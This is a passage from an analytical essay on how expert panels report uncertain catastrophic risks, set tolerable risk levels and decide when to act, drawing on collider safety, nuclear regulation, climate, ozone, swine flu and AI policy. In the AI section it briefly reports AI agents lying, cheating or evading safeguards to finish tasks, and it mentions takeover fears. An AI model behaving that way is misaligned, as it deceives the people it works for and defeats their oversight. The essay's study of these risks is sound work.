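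The panel's next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. Bengio signed the 2023 statement, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the three texts do not independently confirm one another.

### Choosing the wording

A drafter can test a sentence by counting the experts who could sign it. The five experts in the earlier pooling example answered 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.0001%. The table applies this test to six ways of reporting their views.

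| Wording | Experts who could sign | What the reader learns about the size of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| "This risk should be a priority" | Perhaps all five | Nothing |
| "Exceptionally unlikely (0–1%)" | Four | It is at most 1% |
| "About 2.2%", the mean, to within a factor of ten | Two | A figure that most of the panel rejects |
| "About 0.1%", the median, to within a factor of ten | Three | The view of a bare majority |
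| "Between 1 in a million and 1 in 10" | Five | Very little, but the extent of the disagreement is clear |
| All five figures, with reasons | Five | Everything the panel can offer |

Experts can agree more easily on a phrase such as "very unlikely" than on a number because each can interpret the phrase differently, but this also makes it a poor record of what they agreed. For probabilities below 1%, the usual phrases hardly distinguish one risk from another, so the drafter needs numbers. "1 in 10,000" is easier to read than "0.01%". The drafter can add a phrase beside the number for readers who want one.

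A single figure is convenient for calculations, but it suggests a precision that is rare for catastrophes. A range is more honest if the drafter explains what it covers. "Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100" might be the range that a majority of the panel accepts, the middle 90% of one expert's uncertainty, or the span of all the answers, and each of these has different implications for what lies outside it. For these five experts a usable statement might read:

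"Three of five members put the chance that this event kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. One puts it at 1 in 10 and one at 1 in a million. Evidence is limited and agreement is low."

The reasons for the two outlying figures should follow, because a reader can't judge a minority view from its number alone. But including every dissenter can mislead readers. Baum notes the long campaign to spread doubt about climate science, and a text that gave such doubts equal space would misrepresent where the evidence points. The drafter can ask dissenters to give a figure and explain the evidence or mechanism behind it, then report how many members agree with them. Frank von Hippel's footnote to the 1978 reactor review met most of this standard.

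Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend that authors decide where they need a collective view and where they need a range of views before a specific dispute arises. Each author can also write down a private estimate before the group discussion. Groups tend to converge on a view and become too confident in it, and the private estimates let the drafter see whose opinion the final sentence has left out.

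## Settling what level of risk is too high

The tolerable level of a risk is the highest level that those entitled to decide are willing to accept for a given benefit. Scientists need to estimate a probability only precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that level. Suppose a panel reports that a risk lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. If a government will accept no more than 1 in a million, the estimate is precise enough, because the whole range is above the tolerable level. If the government would accept up to 1 in 1,000, the panel needs to narrow the range, because the risk could be on either side of that level.

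Knowing the level early also shows whether scientists can tell if a risk is below it. A fault tree or a long record may be enough to show that a yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000. Kent argued that the tolerable risk of destroying the Earth is about 1 in 10^15 a year, which is far too low for a record of past years to confirm.

### Counting expected deaths

Expected deaths are the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Dar and colleagues had put the risk from RHIC below 1 in 50 million over ten years. Kent pointed out that, with six billion people alive, this bound still allows 120 expected deaths, and the weakest bound in Brookhaven's revised review allows 60,000. Kent tests a bound by supposing that the risk is as high as the bound permits and asking whether the experiment should still go ahead. He thought RHIC would never have won political approval if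 it had been certain to kill 120 people, for instance through radiation. He guessed that most people's limit would be below about ten deaths.

Alvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's safety panel and was one of Dar's co-authors, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. After all, an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year is also around 1 in 50 million, and few people worry about that. But a strangelet would kill everyone at once. Kent relied on two standard principles of risk analysis. The loss of N lives is at least N times as bad as the loss of one, and a gamble is at least as bad as its average result, which is why people buy insurance. Together they imply that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain.

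The comparison already accounts for the experiment's benefits, because anyone who would refuse 120 certain deaths would do so knowing those benefits. A project likely to save thousands of lives could justify a higher number of deaths.

### How Kent reached 1 in 10^15

Kent then looked for a level already in force. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required the yearly risk of serious harm from a radioactive waste site to stay below 1 in 100,000 for the people most exposed. Operators had to keep reducing it until it was below 1 in a million, and rare natural events that could damage the site had their own limit of 1 in a million. The most exposed group usually numbered between a few and a few hundred people, and Kent judged that a typical accident would kill fewer than ten. He took five as the number of deaths, which gives

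0.000001 × 5 = 0.000005 expected deaths a year

To keep expected deaths from the end of the world equally low, its probability would have to be

0.000005 ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10^-15 a year

The RHIC bound of 1 in 500 million a year is about two million times higher.

Counting future generations lowers the tolerable level further. Kent supposed that ten billion people, each living 100 years, could occupy the Earth for another billion years. That makes 10^17 lives, ten million times the number alive at once, which lowers the tolerable level to about 1 in 10^22 a year. He noted that the Board also required equal protection for people living at any time in the future. However, that requirement covers only people who will exist, and extinction would prevent future generations from existing. Kent still thought this was a loss, but conceded that it is hard to say who suffers it. As a test, he asked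 whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone and leaving the planet habitable. People who answer no have little reason to accept the stricter figure.

Even the figure of 10^-15 depends heavily on which policy Kent chose. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, proposed in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* that an accident killing 50 or more people was intolerable if its chance exceeded 1 in 5,000 a year. For 50 deaths, that is 0.01 expected deaths a year. Dividing by a world population of six billion gives a level of about 1 in 600 billion, well over a thousand times as high as Kent's. The RHIC bound is over a thousand times higher still, so Kent's conclusion that the bound alone was not reassuring holds under either standard.

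### What a strict level demands of an argument

The limit that Ord and colleagues worked out for the LHC, assuming that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, is one case of a general rule. If society would accept l expected deaths and 6.5 billion people are alive, the part of the risk that comes from a flawed safety argument must satisfy

P(X|not A) × P(not A) ≤ l ÷ 6,500,000,000

The table extends their calculation to smaller death tolls, keeping their generous assumption that the argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed.

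| Accepted expected deaths | Highest total risk | Highest chance of disaster if the argument is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 6.5 million | 1 in 650 |
| 120 | 1 in 54 million | 1 in 5,400 |
| 1 | 1 in 6.5 billion | 1 in 650,000 |
| 0.000005 (Kent's radiation standard, for one year) | 1 in 1.3 × 10^15 | 1 in 130 billion |

Nobody could defend an estimate as low as 1 in 130 billion for the chance of disaster if the experts are wrong. Kent expected that more theoretical work and a cautious experimental programme could lower the collider bounds by a large factor. But this would mostly reduce the risk that remains if the argument is sound, and the chance of a flaw would then limit how low the bounds could go. Three fully independent arguments, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, could in principle meet Kent's level if the chance of disaster after all three failed was below about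 1 in 1,300. Arguments about the same collision are unlikely to be fully independent. A laboratory could perhaps show that it met a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, but it could not convincingly show that it met Kent's level.

### Levels that regulators use

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its safety goals for nuclear plants on the risks people already run. An average person living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from reactor accidents no greater than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should likewise be no greater than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. Americans' chance of dying in an accident was roughly 1 in 2,000 a year when the NRC adopted the goals in 1986, so the first goal amounts to about 1 in 2 million a year. An operator can't confirm that a plant meets this goal by counting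 deaths, so it has to estimate the risk by combining a fault tree with models of how radiation would escape and spread.

The NRC also uses a figure of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for serious core damage. This is closer to what evidence can support, but the American record of one core melt in nearly 5,000 reactor-years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 1 in 1,000. According to NRC (2000), the agency's advisory committee on reactor safeguards recommended in 1998 making core damage frequency a fundamental goal. The commissioners declined to give that status even to a general statement about preventing severe core damage. They also told staff to state in the policy that safety goals are not limits, so a plant that misses one does not automatically have to close.

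British regulators divide risks into three regions, a scheme that HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. A risk in the middle region is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the boundaries for the risk of death in the nuclear industry as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per plant-year. HSE does not apply the same limits to every industry, because people accept some hazards more readily than others.

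Inspectors can check limits like these against records when the hazard is common. At 1 in 10,000 a year, about 100 of every million people exposed would die each year, which is easy to count. For rare accidents, inspectors again depend on calculation. The limits would also be far too lax for a global catastrophe, since even the lower one would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year if the event killed everyone.

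Littlewood and Strigini examined the strictest of these levels, the aviation target of no more than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers can't show by testing that an aircraft meets this target, and operating experience accumulates slowly. The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), puts commercial traffic at about 100,000 flights a day. If each lasts two hours, the world's airlines need about 14 years to fly a billion hours, and 41 years to fly the three billion that the rule of three requires. Regulators accept an aircraft long before then, based on its design, its component data and the record of similar aircraft.

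### Thresholds for advanced AI

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". Most of the thresholds they have published describe what a model can do, but not how likely it is to cause harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon, a phrase too vague to enforce consistently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a threshold be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict on a model.

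*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the developers' wording for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on whether a model adds expected harm "at severe scale", so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold.

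To make such rules comparable, Anterola and colleagues propose converting them into expected harm a year:

number of attacks × chance that each succeeds × damage per success

For example, suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at a certain kind of attack, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million in harm a year. Anterola and colleagues then adjust the AI-enabled harm for how widely the developer releases the model, since anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public.

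An auditor could apply this formula, but could not yet show that a developer had met a limit set with it. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs for cyberattacks as illustrative. They use an estimate of $500 billion a year for the worldwide cost of cybercrime, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so even several billion dollars of added harm would be undetectable in the total. They found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. For AI systems that automate AI research, they propose a threshold based on a break in the rate of AI progress, which is easier to measure but isn't a probability of harm.

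New laws in California and New York require large developers to mitigate catastrophic risks, which they define as risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The laws set a threshold for the size of the harm but not for its probability.

Many developers also judge a model by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to a baseline, such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can hide a steady rise in total risk. If each release is 10% riskier than the last, the risk doubles within eight releases. European transport regulators use a safer version of the idea, requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the existing one.

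Saeri and colleagues say that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Their panel gave 18 AI risks at least that chance if nobody takes extra precautions. Their co-author Neil Thompson, quoted by GlobeNewswire, compared this with nuclear power and aviation. The comparison is plainly right for one reactor or one aircraft, because 10% over five years is about 2% a year, 200 times the NRC's figure for core damage.

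But the panel was judging a whole technology worldwide, and its definition of catastrophe included $100 billion in losses. By common estimates, Chernobyl and Fukushima each cost more than that. Two such accidents in some 70 years of civil nuclear power imply about a 13% chance of one in any five years, so the world has in practice lived with a comparable risk from reactors. Limits for single plants are therefore the wrong standard for a whole industry. This record still doesn't make 10% acceptable, since governments responded to both accidents by closing plants and tightening rules. Showing that AI met a 10% limit would also require asking another panel.

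### Who decides

In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable level of risk. AI developers have mostly set their own, and at Brookhaven the physicists who assessed the risk also judged it comfortably low. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether scientists can avoid judging how much risk is acceptable.

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all. They can report the probability that a batch of vaccine is safe, and let others decide whether that probability is high enough to give the vaccine to children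 or only to animals. A scientist who simply declared the vaccine safe would be making one decision for every use.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. To report a probability of 1%, he said, a scientist must accept that 1% is the right figure, which raises the same problem. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a hypothesis about it. Heather Douglas later moved the argument to the earlier choices that affect the final probability, such as how to classify an ambiguous tissue sample. She holds that scientists have the same duty as anyone else to consider the consequences of error. Price quotes her comparison between an emergency room, which accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and a criminal court, which lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

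The Brookhaven review supports both sides. In the revised version, Jaffe and colleagues left others to set the acceptable limit, as Jeffrey would have wished. But their bounds still depended on the kind of choices Douglas describes. Using 99% confidence instead of 95% would raise a bound by about half, and using iron as a substitute for gold can lower a bound by a factor of 100,000. Scientists can't avoid such choices, but they can publish the result under each one, as Jaffe and colleagues did, to show readers how much depends on them.

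Deciding how much risk is tolerable is a different task from estimating the risk, and expertise in strange matter doesn't qualify anyone to do it. Kent objected that physicists and administrators had chosen the criteria for RHIC without involving the public or specialists in risk. One way to learn what risks the public will accept is to look at those it already accepts. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) credits the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr with the first formal attempts to answer "How safe is safe enough?" In 1969 Starr estimated that people tolerate about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them. The risk from a collider was imposed on everyone outside physics. However, Starr's method can count a risk as accepted when people put up with it only because they cannot escape it.

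### Would tiny probabilities forbid everything?

If a large enough loss can make a risk unacceptable however small its probability, the method might rule out almost any activity. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger threatens some vast harm unless you hand over your wallet, and whenever you doubt him he makes the harm bigger. Kent's estimate of future lives raises the same problem, because with 10^17 lives at stake, a risk of 1 in 10^15 means an expected loss of 100 lives.

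Kent answered that nobody had yet shown a strict policy to be unworkable, and that regulators should reconsider it if someone did. He also conceded that the benefits can be as speculative as the risks. An experiment might have a tiny chance of leading to a discovery that saves a great many future lives. Nobody can say whether that chance is larger or smaller than the chance of disaster, so calculating whether the benefits outweigh the risks no longer gives useful guidance at such low probabilities.

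Price argues that this difficulty doesn't arise for AI, because the probabilities that experts claim "are very far from tiny". His principle is "big bang, low bar": the worse the possible outcome, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. He takes the accident rate of commercial flights, about 1 in 10 million, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. This limit is less strict than it sounds, since it allows 800 expected deaths among eight billion people and is five times the collider bound that Kent rejected. Yet the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38%, is 38,000 times higher, so a government could raise the limit a thousandfold and still judge the risk too high.

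A sceptic who disputes the claimed probabilities must be very confident that they are wrong to put the risk below Price's limit. Someone who thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the AI specialists are right to say 3% must still put the risk at 3 in 100,000 or more, 300 times the limit. The same arithmetic would help the mugger if every alarming claim deserved a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so it matters who is making the claim. Price accepts this and relies on the expertise of those raising the alarm, who include leading AI researchers. He acknowledges that other leading researchers disagree, but thinks they carry the heavier burden of proof because wrongly dismissing the danger would do far more harm than wrongly accepting it.

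His principle sets a low bar for taking a danger seriously, and it is most convincing as a reason to investigate. Deciding whether to ban the technology would also require weighing what people would lose without it.

### Agreeing the level in advance

Kent proposed that people agree on acceptable bounds on risk before anyone plans a risky experiment, and that researchers then check well in advance whether the experiment can meet them. Experts with no stake in the project should take part. Without an agreed level, those who want to proceed can look for a standard that their results happen to pass.

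A test for acceptable risk gives little reassurance, whatever its merits, if it is first discussed after the results are known. In RHIC's case, people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test" after the first safety reviews had appeared. It would accept an artificial extinction risk if it was smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent reports that many thoughtful people find this reasonable, but he disagrees, because an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one, just as an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. The main RHIC bound, 1 in 500 million a year, would narrowly have failed the test.

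Kent doubted that everyone would ever settle on a single figure, and even his own ranged from 10^-15 to 10^-22. A narrower agreement may be enough. If some people would accept 1,000 expected deaths from an experiment and others only one, they can still agree to stop it when the risk exceeds 1 in 6.5 million and to allow it below 1 in 6.5 billion. They then need to argue only about risks in between. They must also agree on how an assessor will show that a risk is below the limit, including what confidence to require and how to account for the chance that the argument is flawed. Otherwise a laboratory could meet a limit of 10^-15 with a calculation too unreliable to support so small a figure.

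An advance agreement also needs someone other than the project's owner to enforce it, because a company that writes its own limits can drop a risk category at any time. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in its earlier policy that the right cyber threshold was not yet clear, then dropped the cyber category from the 2026 version without settling the question.

The proposal works best for dangers that begin with a decision, such as switching on a collider or releasing an AI model. Nuclear arsenals and greenhouse gases already exist, so governments can use a tolerable level of risk only to work out how far they still have to reduce the risk.

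## Deciding when there is enough agreement to act

Governments usually have to decide what to do about a danger before scientists fully agree about it. They can wait for more agreement if it will come while action can still work. But if agreement will take twenty years and a precaution will work only if taken within five, waiting for agreement amounts to deciding not to act.

### What waiting costs

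Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 100, in any unit. One group of experts gives it a probability of 10% and another gives it 0.1%, and the government finds the two groups equally credible. A precaution costing 2 would prevent the disaster. A study will show which group is right, but there is a probability q that it will be too late to act by the time the study ends.

Acting now costs 2. If the government waits and the study finishes in time, it will either learn that the risk is 10% and pay 2 for the precaution, or learn that the risk is 0.1% and accept an expected loss of 0.1. These average 1.05. If the chance to act closes first, the expected loss is either 10 or 0.1, which averages 5.05. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

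(1 − q) × 1.05 + q × 5.05 = 1.05 + 4q

This is less than 2 only if q is below about 24%. If the chance to act is equally likely to close in any year, a two-year study is worth waiting for when the yearly probability of it closing is below about 13%, and a ten-year study when it is below 2.7%.

The limit on q moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Waiting is right if q is below |
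|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| The study has only an even chance of settling the question | 13% |
| The precaution costs 4 | 65% |
| The loss is 1,000 | 1% |
| The loss is over 2,000 | Waiting is never right |
| The 10% figure has only a 1 in 10 chance of being right | Waiting is always right |

The second row assumes that the government takes the precaution if the study is inconclusive. A 50% chance of settling the question may be too optimistic for some risks, since months of debate hardly brought forecasters closer to agreement on AI risk.

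When the loss is over 2,000, the precaution is worth its cost even at a risk of 0.1%, so the study couldn't change the decision. The same reasoning would rule out waiting whenever the possible loss is human extinction, but only if the precaution stays cheap, and stopping a whole technology might cost a great deal. In the last row, disagreement among experts matters again. Anyone who gives the 10% figure less than about a 19% chance of being right should not pay for the precaution before the study ends, however likely it is that the chance to act will be gone by then. Two governments can therefore accept the same arithmetic and still choose differently because they trust different experts.

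The model leaves out the possibility that the disaster might happen during the wait, and that the precaution might fail or do harm. It counts only average losses, so it gives no extra weight to a loss from which nobody could recover. It also has a single decision-maker, although in practice one country may pay for a precaution that protects another, or take one that a rival ignores. Finally, it treats q as fixed, although a government can sometimes spend money to keep the chance to act open for longer.

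### Greenhouse warming and the ozone layer

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 5 to 6°C. The IPCC published its first assessment 94 years later, in 1990. Ajeya Cotra uses these dates in *Science and speculation* (2026) to show how far scientific agreement can lag behind what individuals have worked out.

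Some of that delay was reasonable. Arrhenius mainly wanted to explain the ice ages, and other physicists soon had seemingly good evidence that extra carbon dioxide would make little difference. Precise, continuous measurements of carbon dioxide in the air began only in 1958. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the amount of carbon dioxide would cause 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming. Governments therefore waited about a decade, not a century, between the first widely respected range and the first IPCC report.

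Obstacles also remained after scientists agreed. In 1990 the IPCC was certain that human emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect, though it expected to need at least another decade to detect the result unmistakably in the temperature record. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992 and agreed binding limits for rich countries in 1997. More than half of the carbon dioxide that people have ever released by burning fossil fuels has entered the air since 1990. Because much of the gas stays in the air for centuries, every year of delay made the remaining options worse, although there was no particular date after which it was too late to act.

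Governments moved faster on the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In September 1987, 13 years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

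Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 while important parts of the scientific case were still unproven. The US National Academy of Sciences had estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 7% in 1976, more than 16% in 1979 and only 2 to 4% in 1984. British scientists had reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985, but chemists and meteorologists still disagreed about its cause. Researchers were flying aircraft into the hole to test whether chlorine was responsible when the negotiators met in Montreal, and they announced their first results two weeks after the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had deliberately left the hole out of their discussions. Firm evidence that ozone was thinning over populated regions came in March 1988.

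Several conditions made it easier to act early. CFCs last in the air for 50 to 100 years, so the harm from waiting would have been slow to undo. Only a few companies made them, and the United States had already banned them from most spray cans in 1978. The treaty also required governments to review the limits regularly in light of new science. They tightened the limits to a full phase-out in 1990, and could have loosened them if the chlorine theory had failed. The delegates therefore needed to agree only that the theory was credible and that a first cut was affordable, and could act without agreeing on how much ozone the world would lose.

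### Mirror-image bacteria

The molecules of life are "handed", like gloves. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror-image bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to infect or digest it. If so, it could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants and spread with little to stop it.

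In December 2024, 38 scientists described this danger in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought such a bacterium was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try to make one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, and asked funders not to fund attempts. They gave no probability of a catastrophe.

Some of them were giving up their own projects. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the lead authors, had been working towards a mirror cell and dropped that goal. Since then, scientists have met in Paris and Manchester to discuss limits on the research, with help from a new charity, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. UNESCO's bioethics committee has also recommended a precautionary moratorium. The restraint is still largely voluntary, and researchers disagree about where it should begin. Mirror-image molecules may make useful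 drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the 2024 authors wanted that work to continue. But a mirror-image ribosome, which assembles proteins, would help to produce such drugs and also remove one of the main barriers to building a mirror cell.

This is the most hopeful of the histories, and also the easiest case. Mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so the authors could publish their reasoning and invite others to find a mistake before anyone was close to creating them. The precaution required little sacrifice because no patient or industry depended on mirror bacteria. As in the example above, where the exact size of a large loss didn't matter, experts could accept the precaution despite different estimates of the danger.

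### The swine flu programme of 1976

Governments can also act too soon. In February 1976 an army recruit died of influenza at Fort Dix in New Jersey. The virus resembled the one experts then blamed for the pandemic of 1918, and tests suggested it had infected more than 200 soldiers. A vaccine would take months to make, so officials believed they had to decide by spring to be ready for winter. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

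Clinics began giving the vaccine in October and reached more than 40 million people in ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. The government suspended the programme in December because some of those vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. Later studies estimated the added risk at roughly one case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, which would have been small compared with the danger of a repeat of 1918.

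The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg reconstructed the decision in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a report for the US health department. They found that the advisers had not stated how likely they thought a pandemic was. The head of the government's disease control centre wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Within days the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget office that projections showed the virus killing a million Americans that year. He was presenting a possibility as a forecast, and the original advice contained no number that anyone could check it against.

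Stating probabilities might not have changed the decision, because an adviser who thought the chance of a pandemic was 5% could reasonably have supported making the vaccine. The larger mistake was to combine two decisions with different deadlines. The government had to order the vaccine in spring, but it could have stored it and waited for a second outbreak before injecting anyone. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, favoured waiting. Others replied that influenza might spread faster than clinics could work. This objection was serious, and the advisers could have tried to test it with figures.

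### The dispute over AI

In their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that forecasters have no comparable past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from, so they can rely only on personal judgement that nobody can check. They concluded that the published probabilities are feelings expressed as numbers.

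They also argued that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that an unverifiable number is not such a reason. They preferred policies that would help whether the risk of extinction was large or negligible. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* reports a similar complaint from Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. She says people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers, such as the use of AI in running nuclear systems, need rigorous assessment.

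The criticism of the numbers is largely sound, but governments probably can't do without them. A government that declines to restrict AI has also made a choice, which is sensible only if the risk is low enough. Price argues that most risk management relies on imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative judgements, and that there is no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options. A decision can require little precision. In the example with two groups of experts, the government didn't need to know the risk itself, only whether the alarming figure had more than about a one in five chance of being right. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nobody can defend even that judgement, and it is certainly what people disagree about most in the case of AI.

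Cotra, a researcher at METR, is much more worried about extinction than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but she sympathizes with them more than most people who share her fears do. She compares science to a court. Judges exclude hearsay even when it would help a jury, because a system that admitted it would go wrong more often. Scientists likewise demand evidence that can persuade people who start from very different beliefs. This makes science slower than its most far-sighted members, but it gives society a body of facts that nearly everyone can accept. Cotra expects that if governments tied policy less closely to established science, they would be much more likely to end up with vaccine bans than with careful rules for AI.

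She also thinks these slow standards have "a serious chance of getting us killed". Her example comes from her own organisation, METR, which in 2025 reported a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year made experienced programmers slightly slower. When its researchers tried to study tools from late 2025, the design no longer worked, because programmers who didn't want to risk having to work without AI left the study or changed which tasks they submitted. The first result, though true of the earlier tools, was out of date before anyone could repeat the experiment on the newer ones.

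Cotra nevertheless believes that consensus could form in time. Ten or fifteen years ago people argued about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised. Developers have now done all three, and there are thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating or evading safeguards to complete a task. She expects that rapid progress will keep producing evidence, so scientific agreement might be "dragged along at the speed of AI". A reader asked how likely this was, and the essay leaves that question open. It makes a good case that scientists will learn about AI faster than they did about the climate, but the answer depends on whether they learn faster than the danger grows.

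### How much time AI leaves

People also disagree about how much time is left. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The article describes this as an outlier even among people who fear an AI takeover, most of whom expect the extreme dangers in a few years. Cotra had become more alarmed by then, saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that such systems kill everyone at about 50%, and he says in the full title that the answers will not come until it is too late.

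Some of the evidence that could settle the timing already exists, but few people have seen it. On 5 November 2026 METR published findings by four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones, they concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. A sceptic of rapid self-improvement complained that too much was missing, and Cotra called for far more concrete evidence. The two disagree about the danger, but both want more evidence. A rule requiring companies to disclose such data to independent scientists would shorten the time to agreement, whichever of them is right.

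In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report called this problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a danger may arrive before they are ready. The swine flu programme was an error of the first kind, and the delay over greenhouse gases was an error of the second. The report doesn't show how to choose between acting and waiting, because it doesn't estimate how bad each error would be or how likely it is that the chance to act will pass before stronger evidence arrives.

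### What a majority of researchers want

Surveys can at least show how many researchers already favour acting. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2% wanted to slow it, 15.7% to pause it temporarily, and 25.5% to keep the present pace.

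The first two groups together make up 54.9%. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, so the true share could be from 45% to 65%. The most worried researchers may also have been more willing to reply. Playtech warns that the results are not a consensus of the scientific community.

The respondents agreed less on the reasons. When asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose misuse by people, 28.2% chose effects on society such as the concentration of power, and 20.4% chose systems pursuing goals their designers never intended. Nearly two-thirds thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8% found this not at all plausible. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance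 to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly good or very good. Someone can consistently expect a good result and still think a one in ten chance of catastrophe is too high.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a much larger survey, in which a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI. The team concluded that their main worry was mostly not the existential threat. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier survey, because a researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10% might still answer "disinformation", which is already happening. Neither survey shows what share of researchers would support a particular law. To find out, someone would need to show a random sample of researchers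 the law's wording and likely costs, and ask whether they support it.

### Steps that can be undone

When experts agree only in part, a government can look for a measure that keeps its options open while they learn more. In the example at the start, suppose q is 40%. Acting at once costs 2 and waiting costs 2.65, so the government should act. Now suppose that a temporary measure costing 0.3 would cut q to 10%. Waiting would then cost 1.45, making the total 1.75. This is less than the cost of either original choice, and both groups of experts could support the measure.

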